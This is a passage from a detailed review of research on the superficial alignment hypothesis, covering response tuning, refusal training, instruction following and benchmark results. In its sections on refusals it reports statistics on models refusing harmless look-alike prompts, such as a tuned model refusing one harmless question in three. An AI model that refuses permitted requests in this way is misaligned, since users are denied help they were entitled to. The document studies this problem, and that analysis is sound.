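An and colleagues deleted the requests from URIAL's examples to make the prompt resemble response tuning. Their main precedent is *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which studied in-context learning on standard tasks such as classification and found that the examples in a prompt help largely by showing the model which labels are possible. Lin and colleagues instead cite the study to show that in-context learning is sensitive to the style of the examples, so they restyled URIAL's answers.

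The precedent is loose, as Kung and Peng's was for response tuning. A short list of labels nearly settles what the model should write, whereas four sample answers to other questions leave almost everything about the next answer undecided. If a prompt of answers alone works for open-ended requests, that success must come mostly from the base model.

An and colleagues started from a version of URIAL with four exchanges, including one in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. They removed the requests, kept the answers, and called the result URIAL-R. They then ran Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on all 1,000 JustEval instructions, including the 200 about safety, with three prompts: URIAL, URIAL-R, and a bare template containing only a query heading, the user's request and an answer heading.

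URIAL-R scored about the same as URIAL on all six of JustEval's measures, for both base models. Both prompts scored much higher than the bare template, although the template's answers were still relevant to the request. An and colleagues publish these scores only as a chart, so small differences between URIAL and URIAL-R are hard to judge. They conclude that base models already have the ability to handle instructions, and that giving them an adequate output distribution helps them use it.

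The result matches the probability argument's prediction that methods which leave the weights unchanged should also bring out the base model's ranking. But the prompts differ in ways other than their examples.

| Prompt | Preamble | Example requests | Example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| URIAL-R | Yes, slightly reworded | No | Yes |
| Bare template | No | No | No |

In URIAL-R's preamble, An and colleagues still tell the model that users put their queries under one heading and that its responses go under another. This describes the relation between requests and responses in plain English, before any examples appear. They also ask for safe, detailed and well-structured answers in an engaging tone, which covers most of what JustEval measures, and they tell the model that it may decline to answer on some topics.

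The bare template has neither the preamble nor the four answers, so when URIAL-R beats it, the experiment cannot show whether the answers or the preamble caused the improvement. Two further prompts would separate their effects, one with the preamble and no examples, and one with the four answers and no preamble. If the preamble alone scored as well as URIAL-R, that result would show that base models can follow a written description of their job, but it would not be evidence about response distributions.

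Some of the improvement may also come from the model ending its answers in the right place. The software cuts off the model's text at the marker that closes an answer in URIAL's format. The bare template lacks the four examples of complete answers in that format, so a model given only the template may be more likely to keep writing after it has answered. Among the hand-written rules, the one that ended the response had the largest effect.

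The comparison between URIAL and URIAL-R isolates the effect of matching requests much better, because the preamble is nearly the same in both. It shows that once a base model has a description of the format and a few good answers, the matching requests add little. This supports the hypothesis, but only to a limited extent, because the model could not have learned much from four requests about how answers depend on requests, and the preamble already stated that they do.

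Response tuning is a better test than prompting because its training data contain only chat tags and a response, with no description of the user's role. Hewitt and colleagues' result held even when they replaced the words in the tags with meaningless letters. The prompting experiments have a different advantage, which is that they couldn't have changed what the base model knows because they leave its weights unchanged. A version of URIAL-R without the preamble would have both advantages and take only an afternoon to run.

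## Learning to refuse from refusals alone

A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" could follow almost any request, unlike a tiramisu recipe, so refusals without their requests don't show a model when to refuse. A useful assistant has to refuse some requests and answer others. Under the idealised formula for response tuning, the ability to tell them apart has to come from pre-training.

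### Mixing refusals into ordinary responses

An and colleagues took 1,000 responses from each of Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA and added 100, 200 or 500 refusals from an existing safety dataset. The refusals also give a reason, for example that the act would be illegal. They trained their four base models on every mixture, once on the responses alone and once with the requests included. For comparison, they also trained models on each set of 1,000 responses with no refusals added.

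They tested the models on unsafe requests from four collections: AdvBench, HarmBench, MaliciousInstruct and XSTest. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on these requests, so they also used the harmless requests in XSTest, which are worded like unsafe ones. A question like "How do I blow up a balloon?" becomes unsafe if "balloon" is changed to "house".

A larger assistant model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, judged whether each response was a refusal. An and colleagues checked it on 120 responses, half of them deliberately difficult, such as a response that opens with a warning but then gives the dangerous information. It classified 118 correctly. But its instructions define a refusal as any response that doesn't try to provide what the user asked for, so off-topic answers also count. This probably inflates the figures only a little, since without added refusals no model "refused"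 more than 17% of the harmless prompts.

### How often the models refuse

The table shows the share of unsafe requests that each model refused after training with 500 refusals, averaged over the four collections. The first figure is for response tuning and the second for instruction tuning.

| Base model | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 88% / 92% | 65% / 93% | 72% / 80% |
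| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% / 91% | 71% / 92% | 85% / 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% / 89% | 39% / 87% | 41% / 69% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45% / 90% | 76% / 86% | under 30% / 69% |

On Alpaca, the response-tuned Gemma-2-9B almost matches the refusal rate of its instruction-tuned version, while the other three models fall 29 to 45 points short of theirs. An and colleagues say that response tuning produces refusal rates approaching those of instruction tuning. That is accurate for Gemma-2-9B on Alpaca and LIMA, but not for Mistral-7B on any dataset.

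They acknowledge a gap between the two methods for Gemma-2-2B, but also say that it largely disappears in larger models. Mistral-7B doesn't fit this explanation. It is much larger than Gemma-2-2B, yet its average across the three datasets is slightly lower.

Response tuning produces more refusals of unsafe requests than instruction tuning in only one case, Llama-3.1-8B trained on LIMA, where the rates are 85% and 77%. The response-tuned model also refuses 29% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 13% for the instruction-tuned model, so at least part of the difference comes from refusing more often in general.

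An and colleagues report one training run for each combination, and the results are erratic. Response-tuned Mistral-7B on LIMA refused 60% of unsafe requests after training with 100 refusals, 45% with 200 and 41% with 500. Instruction-tuned Mistral-7B on Dolly also varied, going from 87% to 67% and back to 87%. A difference of 10 or even 20 points in a single cell of the table could therefore be due to chance.

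Averages over the twelve combinations of model and dataset are more reliable. Adding 500 refusals raised the refusal rate on unsafe requests from 29% to about 60% for response-tuned models and from 25% to 85% for instruction-tuned ones, so response tuning produced about half the improvement. On ordinary requests, response tuning closed over 90% of the gap in chess-style ratings between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The two scales aren't comparable, but training without the requests does more visible harm to refusals.

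Extra refusals don't make up for the missing requests. With only 100 refusals, each paired with its request, the instruction-tuned models refused 78% of unsafe requests and 15% of the harmless look-alikes. With 500 refusals and no requests, the response-tuned models refused about 60% and 19%. Because they refused fewer unsafe requests but more harmless ones, they are worse at choosing what to refuse, not just more reluctant to refuse.

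### Refusing more of everything

XSTest shows how many of the additional refusals were appropriate. These are the response-tuned models' refusal rates on its two halves, before and after An and colleagues added 500 refusals to the Alpaca responses.

| Base model | Unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 74% → 91% | 17% → 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% → 90% | 10% → 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% → 73% | 7% → 12% |
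| Gemma-2-2B | 27% → 66% | 10% → 14% |

Measured in percentage points, Gemma-2-9B, which has the best overall refusal rate, looks the least selective. Its refusals rose by 17 points on unsafe prompts and by 15 on harmless ones. But it was already refusing most of the unsafe prompts, so it had less room to improve there. The rise amounts to about two thirds of the unsafe prompts it had previously answered, but less than a fifth of the harmless ones. By this measure the model does distinguish between the two, although it still refused one harmless question in three, which would irritate users.

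The two weakest models on Alpaca, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, added very few false refusals. They often failed to refuse when they should have, but the refusals they learned were mostly correct.

Across all twelve combinations, the share of XSTest's unsafe prompts that response-tuned models refused rose from 35% to 72%, while the share of safe prompts they refused rose from 10% to 19%. A model that had learned only how common refusals are would have refused safe and unsafe prompts equally often. Something in the base model must therefore help separate unsafe requests from harmless ones, even when they are worded similarly.

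There are two reasons to think these figures overstate how well response tuning works. Response tuning comes closest to instruction tuning on XSTest, where the average gap on unsafe prompts is 15 points. On MaliciousInstruct the gap is 36 points (46% against 82%), and that collection has no harmless prompts, so it can't be used to check whether the models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

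The false-refusal rates are also probably too low for both methods. In *Refuse without Refusal*, a follow-up by two members of the same team, Kim and Kim (2026) built a similar judge that had the same 98% accuracy on 120 examples. They then compared it with human judgements of a model's answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.48, because the judge accepted answers that partly refused or sidestepped the question. A stricter prompt raised agreement to 0.81.

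### Refusals that describe the missing request

An and colleagues removed the requests, but some of the refusals still contain clues to them. One of the printed examples is a refusal to help with violence towards animals, and another is a refusal to help commit a crime. Given a request about hurting a dog, a base model could favour the refusal about animals by matching subjects, as in the ranking test, without recognising the request as unsafe.

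Matching subjects can't be the whole explanation, because XSTest's harmless prompts share much of their vocabulary with its unsafe ones. But matching does make the test easier than it first appears, and it might help more on requests that name the harm than on indirect ones.

Kim and Kim found that the content of refusals affects how selectively a model refuses. They combined 1,024 ordinary pairs of instructions and responses with 256 refusals, and kept the requests in the training data. In one comparison, the reason for refusing either named the forbidden act, such as counterfeiting money, or referred vaguely to "this kind of behavior". Llama-3.1-8B answered 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on specific reasons and 66% after training on vague ones. Mistral-7B answered 83% and 69%, respectively.

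The opening apology had an even larger effect. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of the harmless prompts after training on refusals with both an apology and a reason, but 71% after training on the reasons alone. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason lowered the figure to 44%, so a fixed opening causes most of the drop even when it is friendly. In all of these conditions, the model complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests in either of the two main collections.

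The refusals that An and colleagues print begin with an apology and then give reasons, some specific and some general. If Kim and Kim's results carry over to response tuning, the apologies made the models less selective about what they refuse, and the specific reasons made them more selective. A model trained on apologies alone, with no requests or reasons, would get no clues about which requests to refuse. If it still refused selectively, that would be much stronger evidence that the base model recognises unsafe requests.

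### Refusal before any fine-tuning

The response-tuned models refused 29% of unsafe requests even when An and colleagues had added no refusals, which suggests that some of the behaviour was there before tuning. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this directly on three base models, including Gemma-2-9B. On average, the models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their assistant versions refused 90% and 3%. One of the three, LLaMA-1-7B, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the harmful requests, usually in short, blunt sentences. In a later check, Pythia-12B, an older model with public training data, refused 13%.

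Newer results vary even more. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that base models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Ministral families refused 97.5%, 47.5% and 29.5% of the same 200 harmful requests. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), an OLMo base model rarely refused, but every later version of it refused nearly all the test prompts. Some developers may now be teaching refusal during pre-training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset of harmful web pages rewritten as dialogues in which an assistant declines to help.

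A base model that rarely refuses may still detect that a request is harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that base models' internal activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts, in much the same way as in the assistants built from them. This difference helps response tuning only if it also affects what the model writes.

The first few words of an answer can affect whether a base model refuses and how selectively. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied the opening of each answer and let the base model Olmo-3-7B continue. When the answer began with "I'm sorry", the model tended to refuse both safe and unsafe XSTest prompts, including a harmless question about stopping a Python process. When answers began with "Okay,", 42.4% of those to unsafe prompts contained harmful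 content. Placing a full stop and a blank line before "Okay" reduced that to 0.2% and made the refusals more selective. In the published examples, this opening leads the model to reason about the request before answering.

The apology result suggests why training on refusals without the requests is risky. Once a model has written "I'm sorry", it is likely to complete the refusal whether or not the request deserves one, so it has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones mostly in the first few tokens. After response tuning, only the base model's existing preferences keep it from opening its answer to a harmless question with an apology.

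An and colleagues read their results as evidence that pre-training enables models to understand requests and decide how to handle them. The XSTest results support much of this, since the response-tuned models refuse unsafe prompts far more often than harmless look-alikes. The differences between base models also make sense if some start fine-tuning with a stronger tendency to refuse harmful requests. But recognising a dangerous request is only part of learning when to refuse. This test supports the 2025 hypothesis, that base models already have the ability, more than the 2024 one, because supplying only the right kind of response produced about half the improvement that came from supplying the requests as well.

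## Where a response distribution is not enough

Refusing well requires a model to make one judgement about a request. Other requests require it to follow several details at once, such as how many items the user wants and how to punctuate them, or to work something out before answering. If the instructions in the training data teach a model anything that good responses alone do not, the effect is likely to appear in how it handles these other requests.

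### Counting the requirements a response meets

InFoBench, a set of 500 test instructions, splits each instruction into separate requirements. A judge decides whether the response meets each one, and the score is the fraction of requirements met. A fluent answer that ignores half of the requirements scores 0.5.

An and colleagues ran the test on the Alpaca-trained versions of their four base models. The last column gives the share of instruction tuning's improvement that response tuning also produced.

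| Base model | Untuned | Responses only | With instructions | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 90% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 83% |

With 500 instructions, each score has a standard error of roughly two points, so Mistral's gap of four points could be due to chance. It is less likely that all four models fell short by chance. The gap is narrower for Gemma-2-9B than for Gemma-2-2B, as the probability argument predicts for better base models, but the gap for Llama-3.1-8B is as wide as for the smallest model.

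On average, the response-tuned models miss about 31% of the requirements and the instruction-tuned models about 25%. The difference matters more to a user who needs every requirement met. If an instruction had five requirements and meeting each one were independent of meeting the others, Llama-3.1-8B would meet all five 27% of the time with instruction tuning and 16% of the time with response tuning. Real requirements aren't independent, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how often a model would meet all five.

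The shares in the last column may also make response tuning look better than it is. The untuned models score between 0.21 and 0.36, although the student raters accepted at most 6% of their answers to ordinary requests. Some requirements must therefore be easy to meet, perhaps because any text on the right subject satisfies them. An and colleagues report only the overall score, so it is unclear whether response tuning does equally well on subject matter and on exact layout. If the probability argument is right, it should do much worse on layout.

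### Keywords in the wrong place

One instruction is to write five open-ended questions about thermodynamics for a high school physics exam, each followed by at least two keywords in brackets, separated by a semicolon.

The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B ends its first question with "[temperature; pressure]". The response-tuned version puts "[Heat, Temperature, Expansion]" before its first question, using commas instead of semicolons. After the question, it adds a request in parentheses for a brief explanation and an example, which the user didn't ask for.

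By one way of counting, the instruction contains eight requirements:

- there are five questions
- they are open-ended
- they are about thermodynamics
- they suit a high school exam
- each has at least two keywords
- the keywords are in brackets
- a semicolon separates them
- they come after the question

If the response-tuned model's list has five items, the model meets the first six requirements and misses the last two, for a score of 75%. An and colleagues say the instruction-tuned model follows the instruction exactly. A strict examiner might disagree, because that model puts the brackets before the question mark and counts "heat transfer" as two keywords.

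As with the recipe in grams, both layouts are good responses in general, so the choice between them falls to the base model.

The response-tuned Llama model can meet some exact requirements. Another request is for a three-layer neural network in Python, with three named arguments, one activation function for the hidden layers and a different one for the output. The model meets all of these conditions, and its code differs from the instruction-tuned model's only in the names of the layers. Web text contains a lot of code next to descriptions of what it does, so the base model may already assign much higher probability to code that matches the description. Its training data probably contained far fewer exam questions with keywords in a prescribed layout.

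A third example shows a loss that InFoBench wouldn't detect. Asked for common topics in computer science interviews, the instruction-tuned model writes a numbered list and the response-tuned model writes a paragraph. GPT-4 preferred the list, although the user didn't ask for one. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model more likely to write a list when the instruction asks for ideas. Some of the shortfall in general win rates may come from not learning conventions like this one.

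### Training on damaged instructions

If the wording of the training instructions teaches models to follow exact requests, damaging that wording should make them worse at it. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested a neighbouring question, which is whether damaged instructions make models more tolerant of careless users. They fine-tuned four base models on about 123,000 examples from three datasets, damaging between none and all of the instructions. They used six kinds of damage:

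- removing common words such as "the" and "of"
- shuffling a quarter of the words
- deleting a quarter of the words
- replacing a quarter of the words
- inserting extra words
- misspelling a quarter of the words

They left the material that an instruction refers to, such as a paragraph to summarise, intact.

The table shows accuracy on undamaged test questions for the two Llama-3.1 models. Big-Bench Hard is a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

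| Base model | Test | Untuned | Clean instructions | All instructions damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | MMLU | 65.8% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| 8B | Big-Bench Hard | 64.5% | 63.0% | 66.2% |
| 8B | GSM8K | 56.3% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| 70B | MMLU | 75.8% | 78.1% | 78.6% |
| 70B | Big-Bench Hard | 78.3% | 81.8% | 81.7% |
| 70B | GSM8K | 80.2% | 82.3% | 82.0% |

Damaging every instruction did not measurably hurt performance. But tuning on clean instructions barely helped either, at least for the 8B model, so these tests can't show much about which part of instruction tuning matters. They also include solved examples in the prompt, which show the model what kind of answer to give.

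In a more informative side experiment, Alajrami and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GPT-4's responses to the Alpaca instructions after shuffling the words in each instruction. Their benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives informative answers without repeating common falsehoods. The untuned model scored 33.5%, the version trained on clean instructions 60.2%, and the version trained on shuffled instructions 61.3%. On this benchmark, tuning greatly improved the score, whether or not the instructions were shuffled.

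This fits the output-space hypothesis and extends what Kung and Peng found with cut-down task definitions to much larger models. But the evidence is limited, because a shuffled request for a tiramisu recipe without eggs still contains the words "tiramisu", "without" and "eggs". Those words indicate what the response is about, and often what the user wanted. Shuffling does destroy information about order, such as a requirement to put keywords after a question, but none of the tests has such requirements. The study therefore doesn't show whether damaged instructions would lower scores on InFoBench.

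### When the usual answer overrides the instruction

*Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2025) examines instructions about format. Developers often build a model that can discuss images by attaching an image encoder to an existing assistant and fine-tuning the combination. The resulting model can be worse at following instructions than the original assistant. When told to label a film review with the single word "positive" or "negative", it may reply with a sentence saying the review is positive.

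To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4 write 5,000 questions and answers about photographs, in two versions. In one version, each question included an instruction about the answer's format, which the answer was meant to follow. The other version had no format instructions and used ordinary answers. They trained models on each version and tested them on sorting texts into two classes. Some tests used the natural labels, some used meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar", and some swapped "positive" and "negative", so that a model had to follow the instruction rather than use the labels in their usual sense.

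The score combines precision, the share of the model's words that belong in the answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model includes. If the right answer is "positive" and the model writes "the movie review is positive", recall is 1. Precision is 1/4, since the scoring ignores "the", and the combined score is

2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4

Models trained with format instructions scored higher than those trained without them, whether the training used images or only written captions. Adding the 5,000 examples to a standard set of 150,000 without format instructions also raised the scores. With Llama 3.1 as the underlying assistant, recall rose only from 66.9% to 67.4%, so most of that improvement came from leaving out unwanted words. With Llama 2, recall rose more, from 49.9% to 59.8%.

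The models in this study began as assistants that could already follow such instructions. Training on ordinary answers seems to have made full sentences so much more probable that the models wrote them even when the user asked for one word. This is a risk for any method that strengthens a general style of response, which is most of what response tuning does.

The experiment can't show that the format instructions prevented the damage, because the two versions of the data also had different answers. The answers written to a format were more varied, and that variety alone might have kept the models from settling into full sentences. Training on the same answers without the format instructions would have separated the two explanations. Also, when Shiono and colleagues checked 100 examples, they found that 17% of the answers did not follow their format instruction.

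### Skills that improve with more examples

Following a format requires the model to notice a detail of the request, but solving a problem requires more. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that fine-tuning can improve problem-solving well beyond what a few stylistic examples achieve. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on one task at a time, increasing the number of examples in steps from 100 to the full dataset.

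| Task | Test | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GSM8K | 7,500 |
| Questions that need two facts | SubQA | 2,700 |
| Programming | HumanEval+ | 10,000 |
| Following instructions, difficult examples | IFEval | 5,000 |
| Following instructions, Dolly | IFEval | 15,000 |

They report that performance P grows with the number of examples D as a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b differs between models and tasks. Under such a law, multiplying the data by ten always multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 5, an invented value, that factor would be about 1.6. Curves for better base models stayed above those for weaker ones, and the 70-billion-parameter models improved faster with more data than the small ones. The fit was less regular for IFEval than for mathematics, programming and two-fact questions.

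A power law can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Each curve has at most six dataset sizes, so other shapes that rise quickly and then flatten might fit just as well. It is safer to conclude that scores were still improving after thousands of examples, whereas the original superficial alignment hypothesis suggests that a small set should be enough.

To separate style from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the mistakes in wrong answers from Llama-3 models trained on 0, 100, 1,000 and all of the training examples. The training solutions to the mathematics problems have a fixed layout of smaller questions and answers, followed by a marker and the result. Models learned this layout, and the similar one for two-fact questions, from about 100 examples, but they kept making fewer mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic as the number of examples grew.

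For the 8B model, they also report that the number of wrong answers correlates more strongly with reasoning errors than with formatting errors (r² of 0.98 against 0.93 for mathematics, and 0.99 against 0.83 for two-fact questions). These correlations add little, because each is based on four versions of one model. The counts themselves are better evidence, because a model that makes almost no formatting mistakes and still gets many problems wrong has something other than format left to learn.

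### A judge that preferred the wrong answers

Raghavendra and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. GPT-4o then chose between their answers.

| | GSM8K | SubQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after LIMA | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy after task examples | 46.5% | 36% |
| Judge preferred the LIMA model | 84.4% | 20% |
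| Judge preferred the task model | 0.24% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge nearly always preferred the LIMA model, even though it was right less than a third as often as the task model. The judging prompt came from LIMA, which used it to assess general answers, and the task model's solutions are terse and oddly laid out. On two-fact questions, the judge's preferences agreed with accuracy.

The result for mathematics is another reason not to read near parity in win rates as parity on problems that have a right answer.

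### Learning a skill or bringing one out

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the training taught a new ability. The base model might already be able to solve the problems but rarely produce a useful attempt, and training on a thousand worked solutions might mostly teach it to work step by step.

The GSM8K results of An and colleagues offer some support for this reply. Their Llama-3.1-8B models trained on LIMA scored 50.6% when the training data included instructions and 49.3% when it didn't, far above the 14.7% that Raghavendra and colleagues report for LIMA training. An and colleagues used a slightly newer base model, but they also put eight solved problems in the prompt, which may have had much of the effect that a thousand training examples had in the other study. Across all base models and datasets, none of An and colleagues' 24 tuned models scored higher on GSM8K than its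 untuned base model. General assistant data doesn't seem to add mathematical skill, whether or not it includes the instructions.

Raghavendra and colleagues' final experiment can be interpreted in the same two ways. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. One was direct, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the other was harder, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version already trained on two-fact questions, and gave both models the relevant event in the prompt.

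The trained model correctly answered 86% of the direct questions and 71% of the harder ones, while the base model correctly answered 49% and 34%. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning helps a model use new knowledge. But the base model missed about half of the direct questions even though it was given the answers, which is more likely a failure to respond properly than a failure to reason. The same failure could explain most of the gap on the harder questions, since the gap is 37 points on both the direct and the harder questions.

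Even if long training does teach mathematics, the model may be learning it from the solutions. A worked solution to a GSM8K problem restates the smaller questions and most of the numbers, so a model trained on solutions alone would still see thousands of correct steps. It might get better at arithmetic without ever seeing a problem in the user's turn. The power-law result is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that pre-training supplies nearly all abilities than to the claim that fine-tuning can work without instructions. Raghavendra and colleagues always trained on problems together with their solutions, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the problems from the effect of the solutions.

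### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of an assistant's advantage over the pre-trained model comes from choosing different words while processing the text in the same way. The earlier layers of a language model, f, combine information from different parts of the text so far, x, into a list of numbers, h = f(x). The last layer only converts h into a score for each possible next token, by multiplying it by a matrix W.

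They froze the base model's earlier layers and trained a correction ΔW to its last layer, so that the scores became

(W + ΔW) f(x)

They chose ΔW to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to those of a finished assistant given the same text. They did not change how the base model processed the request. They described whatever this altered model could do as superficial.

The table gives their results for Llama-2, with the official chat version as the assistant. On the last two tests, which measure harmful and toxic output, a lower score is better.

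| Test | Size | Base | New last layer | Assistant | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7B | 0.037 | 0.140 | 0.230 | 53% |
| | 13B | 0.066 | 0.226 | 0.324 | 62% |
| TruthfulQA | 7B | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 94% |
| | 13B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 67% |
| AdvBench | 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| | 13B | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| ToxiGen | 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| | 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

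The new last layer accounts for all of the improvement in safety, most of it in truthfulness and a little over half of it in mathematics. The perfect safety results warrant some caution because the table does not measure false refusals.

In one GSM8K problem, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen small cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model adds the three prices and answers $203. With the new last layer, the model starts with "To find the total cost" and correctly works out $204, $160 and $330, but adds them up to $894. The assistant gets the right total, $694.

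A change in style can improve accuracy, because opening with "To find" leads the model into a calculation it would otherwise have skipped. The final sum requires combining the three earlier results, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of deeper knowledge that the last layer can't supply. They find the same pattern across positions in a response. After the correction, the altered model nearly matches the assistant over the first ten or so tokens, and the remaining differences come later.

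Their "superficial" change is much more flexible than the one in the probability argument. The last layer of the 7B model has about 131 million weights, and its inputs already reflect the request, so training it could teach the model to refuse only dangerous requests. The result is good evidence that the base model already represents much of the information about a request that an assistant needs. It doesn't show that applying the same shift to every request would be enough.

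The unexplained 40% or so of the improvement in mathematics is also hard to interpret. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a last layer can extract. A small change elsewhere in the network might bring out more of the mathematics. In their experiments, training only the last layer gave lower accuracy and a larger change than other methods.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

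Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the size of a change without restricting where it happens. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given access to θ

If a base model needs only a short program to do well at a task that would otherwise need a very long one, the model must already contain most of the information the task requires. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that this is true of many difficult tasks of practical interest.

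No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers looked for short ones and treated their lengths as upper limits. They built three kinds:

- A program can contain a prompt with examples.
- It can contain training examples, compressed with the help of the model itself, and fine-tune the model on them before answering.
- It can contain the weights of a small adapter.

The length counts the Python script and any data or weights it carries, but not standard software libraries or the model.

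Some of the programs are very small. With a minimal prompt, the three base models solve between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A 545-byte program raises the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and well over half of those bytes are probably the script. With a program of about 150 kilobytes, the model reaches 78.4%. A 499-byte program improves Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale.

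This is a strong answer to the power-law objection, at least for recent models. Performance can keep improving with more examples even when a very short program already achieves most of that performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that the last few points may take far more information, so they compare whole curves of program length against score rather than choosing a cut-off for what counts as superficial.

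Their measure is less useful for deciding whether responses are enough, because it counts how much information a program adds, not what that information is about. The prompts and training sets contain questions as well as answers, so the added information could come from either. Even a short program could contain the one detail that matters. To measure what the instructions contribute, one could build matching programs from responses alone and see how much longer they had to be to reach the same score.

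### Before and after post-training

The same researchers applied their method to Olmo3-7B at different points in training. Without pre-training, the model's best scores were 1.1% on GSM8K and 26.6% on IFEval. After pre-training, they were 67.6% and 68.5%. IFEval scores can overstate how well a model follows instructions, because a model that has learned almost no language can still meet some of the test's conditions, such as avoiding commas.

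Reaching those scores took fairly long programs, about 600 kilobytes for GSM8K and 3 megabytes for IFEval. SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, needed a 6.2-gigabyte program to reach its best GSM8K score. That is about the size of all its weights, so the program in effect contained a complete new copy of the model. A shorter program may exist, but this result is not evidence that the change was small.

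After post-training (everything developers do to turn the base model into an assistant), programs longer than about one kilobyte made little difference. Post-training also raised the best scores, with SmolLM3 going from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. The lower figures are the best that any method achieved with the pre-trained model, including fine-tuning on examples of the task, so post-training did more than save the user from writing a good prompt.

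Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the shorter programs as evidence that post-training makes abilities the model already had easier to access. The higher scores suggest that post-training may also have added abilities, although a better method might have achieved higher scores with the pre-trained model. Both models' post-training data included the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval, which probably accounts for part of the change. The comparison also treats post-training as one step, so it can't show which stage improved which skill, and it doesn't test tool use.

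These gains are larger than any shortfall that An and colleagues found on InFoBench, and it isn't obvious how response tuning could produce all of them. Training on good responses without the problems might still teach a model some mathematics. But reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs the problems, because a program can't check an answer without being given the question.

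## Whether base models had already seen instructions and answers

Response tuning removes the instructions from the fine-tuning data, but the pre-training data may have included millions of instructions, each followed by its answer. If so, the experiments show only that a model can learn from paired instructions and responses before fine-tuning, not that it can become an assistant without learning from such pairs.

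Instructions and answers in the pre-training text are not always a problem for the output-space hypothesis, which assumes that pre-training taught the model which response fits which request. An and colleagues propose question-and-answer threads as a likely source of this knowledge. But if developers add instruction-tuning data to the pre-training text, the model is no longer a base model in the usual sense, because it has already had some of the training meant to make it an assistant. Response tuning would then finish what instruction tuning had begun, and its success would be weak evidence about what models learn from ordinary text.

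### Three sources of paired text

People wrote many questions and answers online and in print for reasons unrelated to training models. On Stack Exchange, someone asks why a sponge cake sinks and other people reply. Advice columns, interviews and exam papers with solutions also pair questions with answers. A model can learn from this text that answers follow questions, but the text probably contains fewer requests such as "Write a cover letter for a job in a bakery", followed by the letter.

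People have posted their conversations with chatbots online since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so web text written since then can include all kinds of requests, with answers and refusals in an assistant's style. A developer who collects web pages in bulk may not know how many of these transcripts they contain.

Developers can also add such data deliberately. *Safety Pretraining*, for example, adds dialogues in which an assistant declines harmful requests. Deliberate additions undermine the experiments most, because they can have the same tasks and format as the instruction tuning that researchers think they have left out.

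### What OLMo rules out

Hewitt and colleagues chose their two base models with possible exposure to instruction data in mind. Llama-2-7B is the stronger model, but they had no guarantee that its developers had kept such data out of pre-training. The developers of OLMo-7B-Feb2024 had said publicly that they did not intentionally include any. After response tuning, both models had a win rate of about 43% against their instruction-tuned versions.

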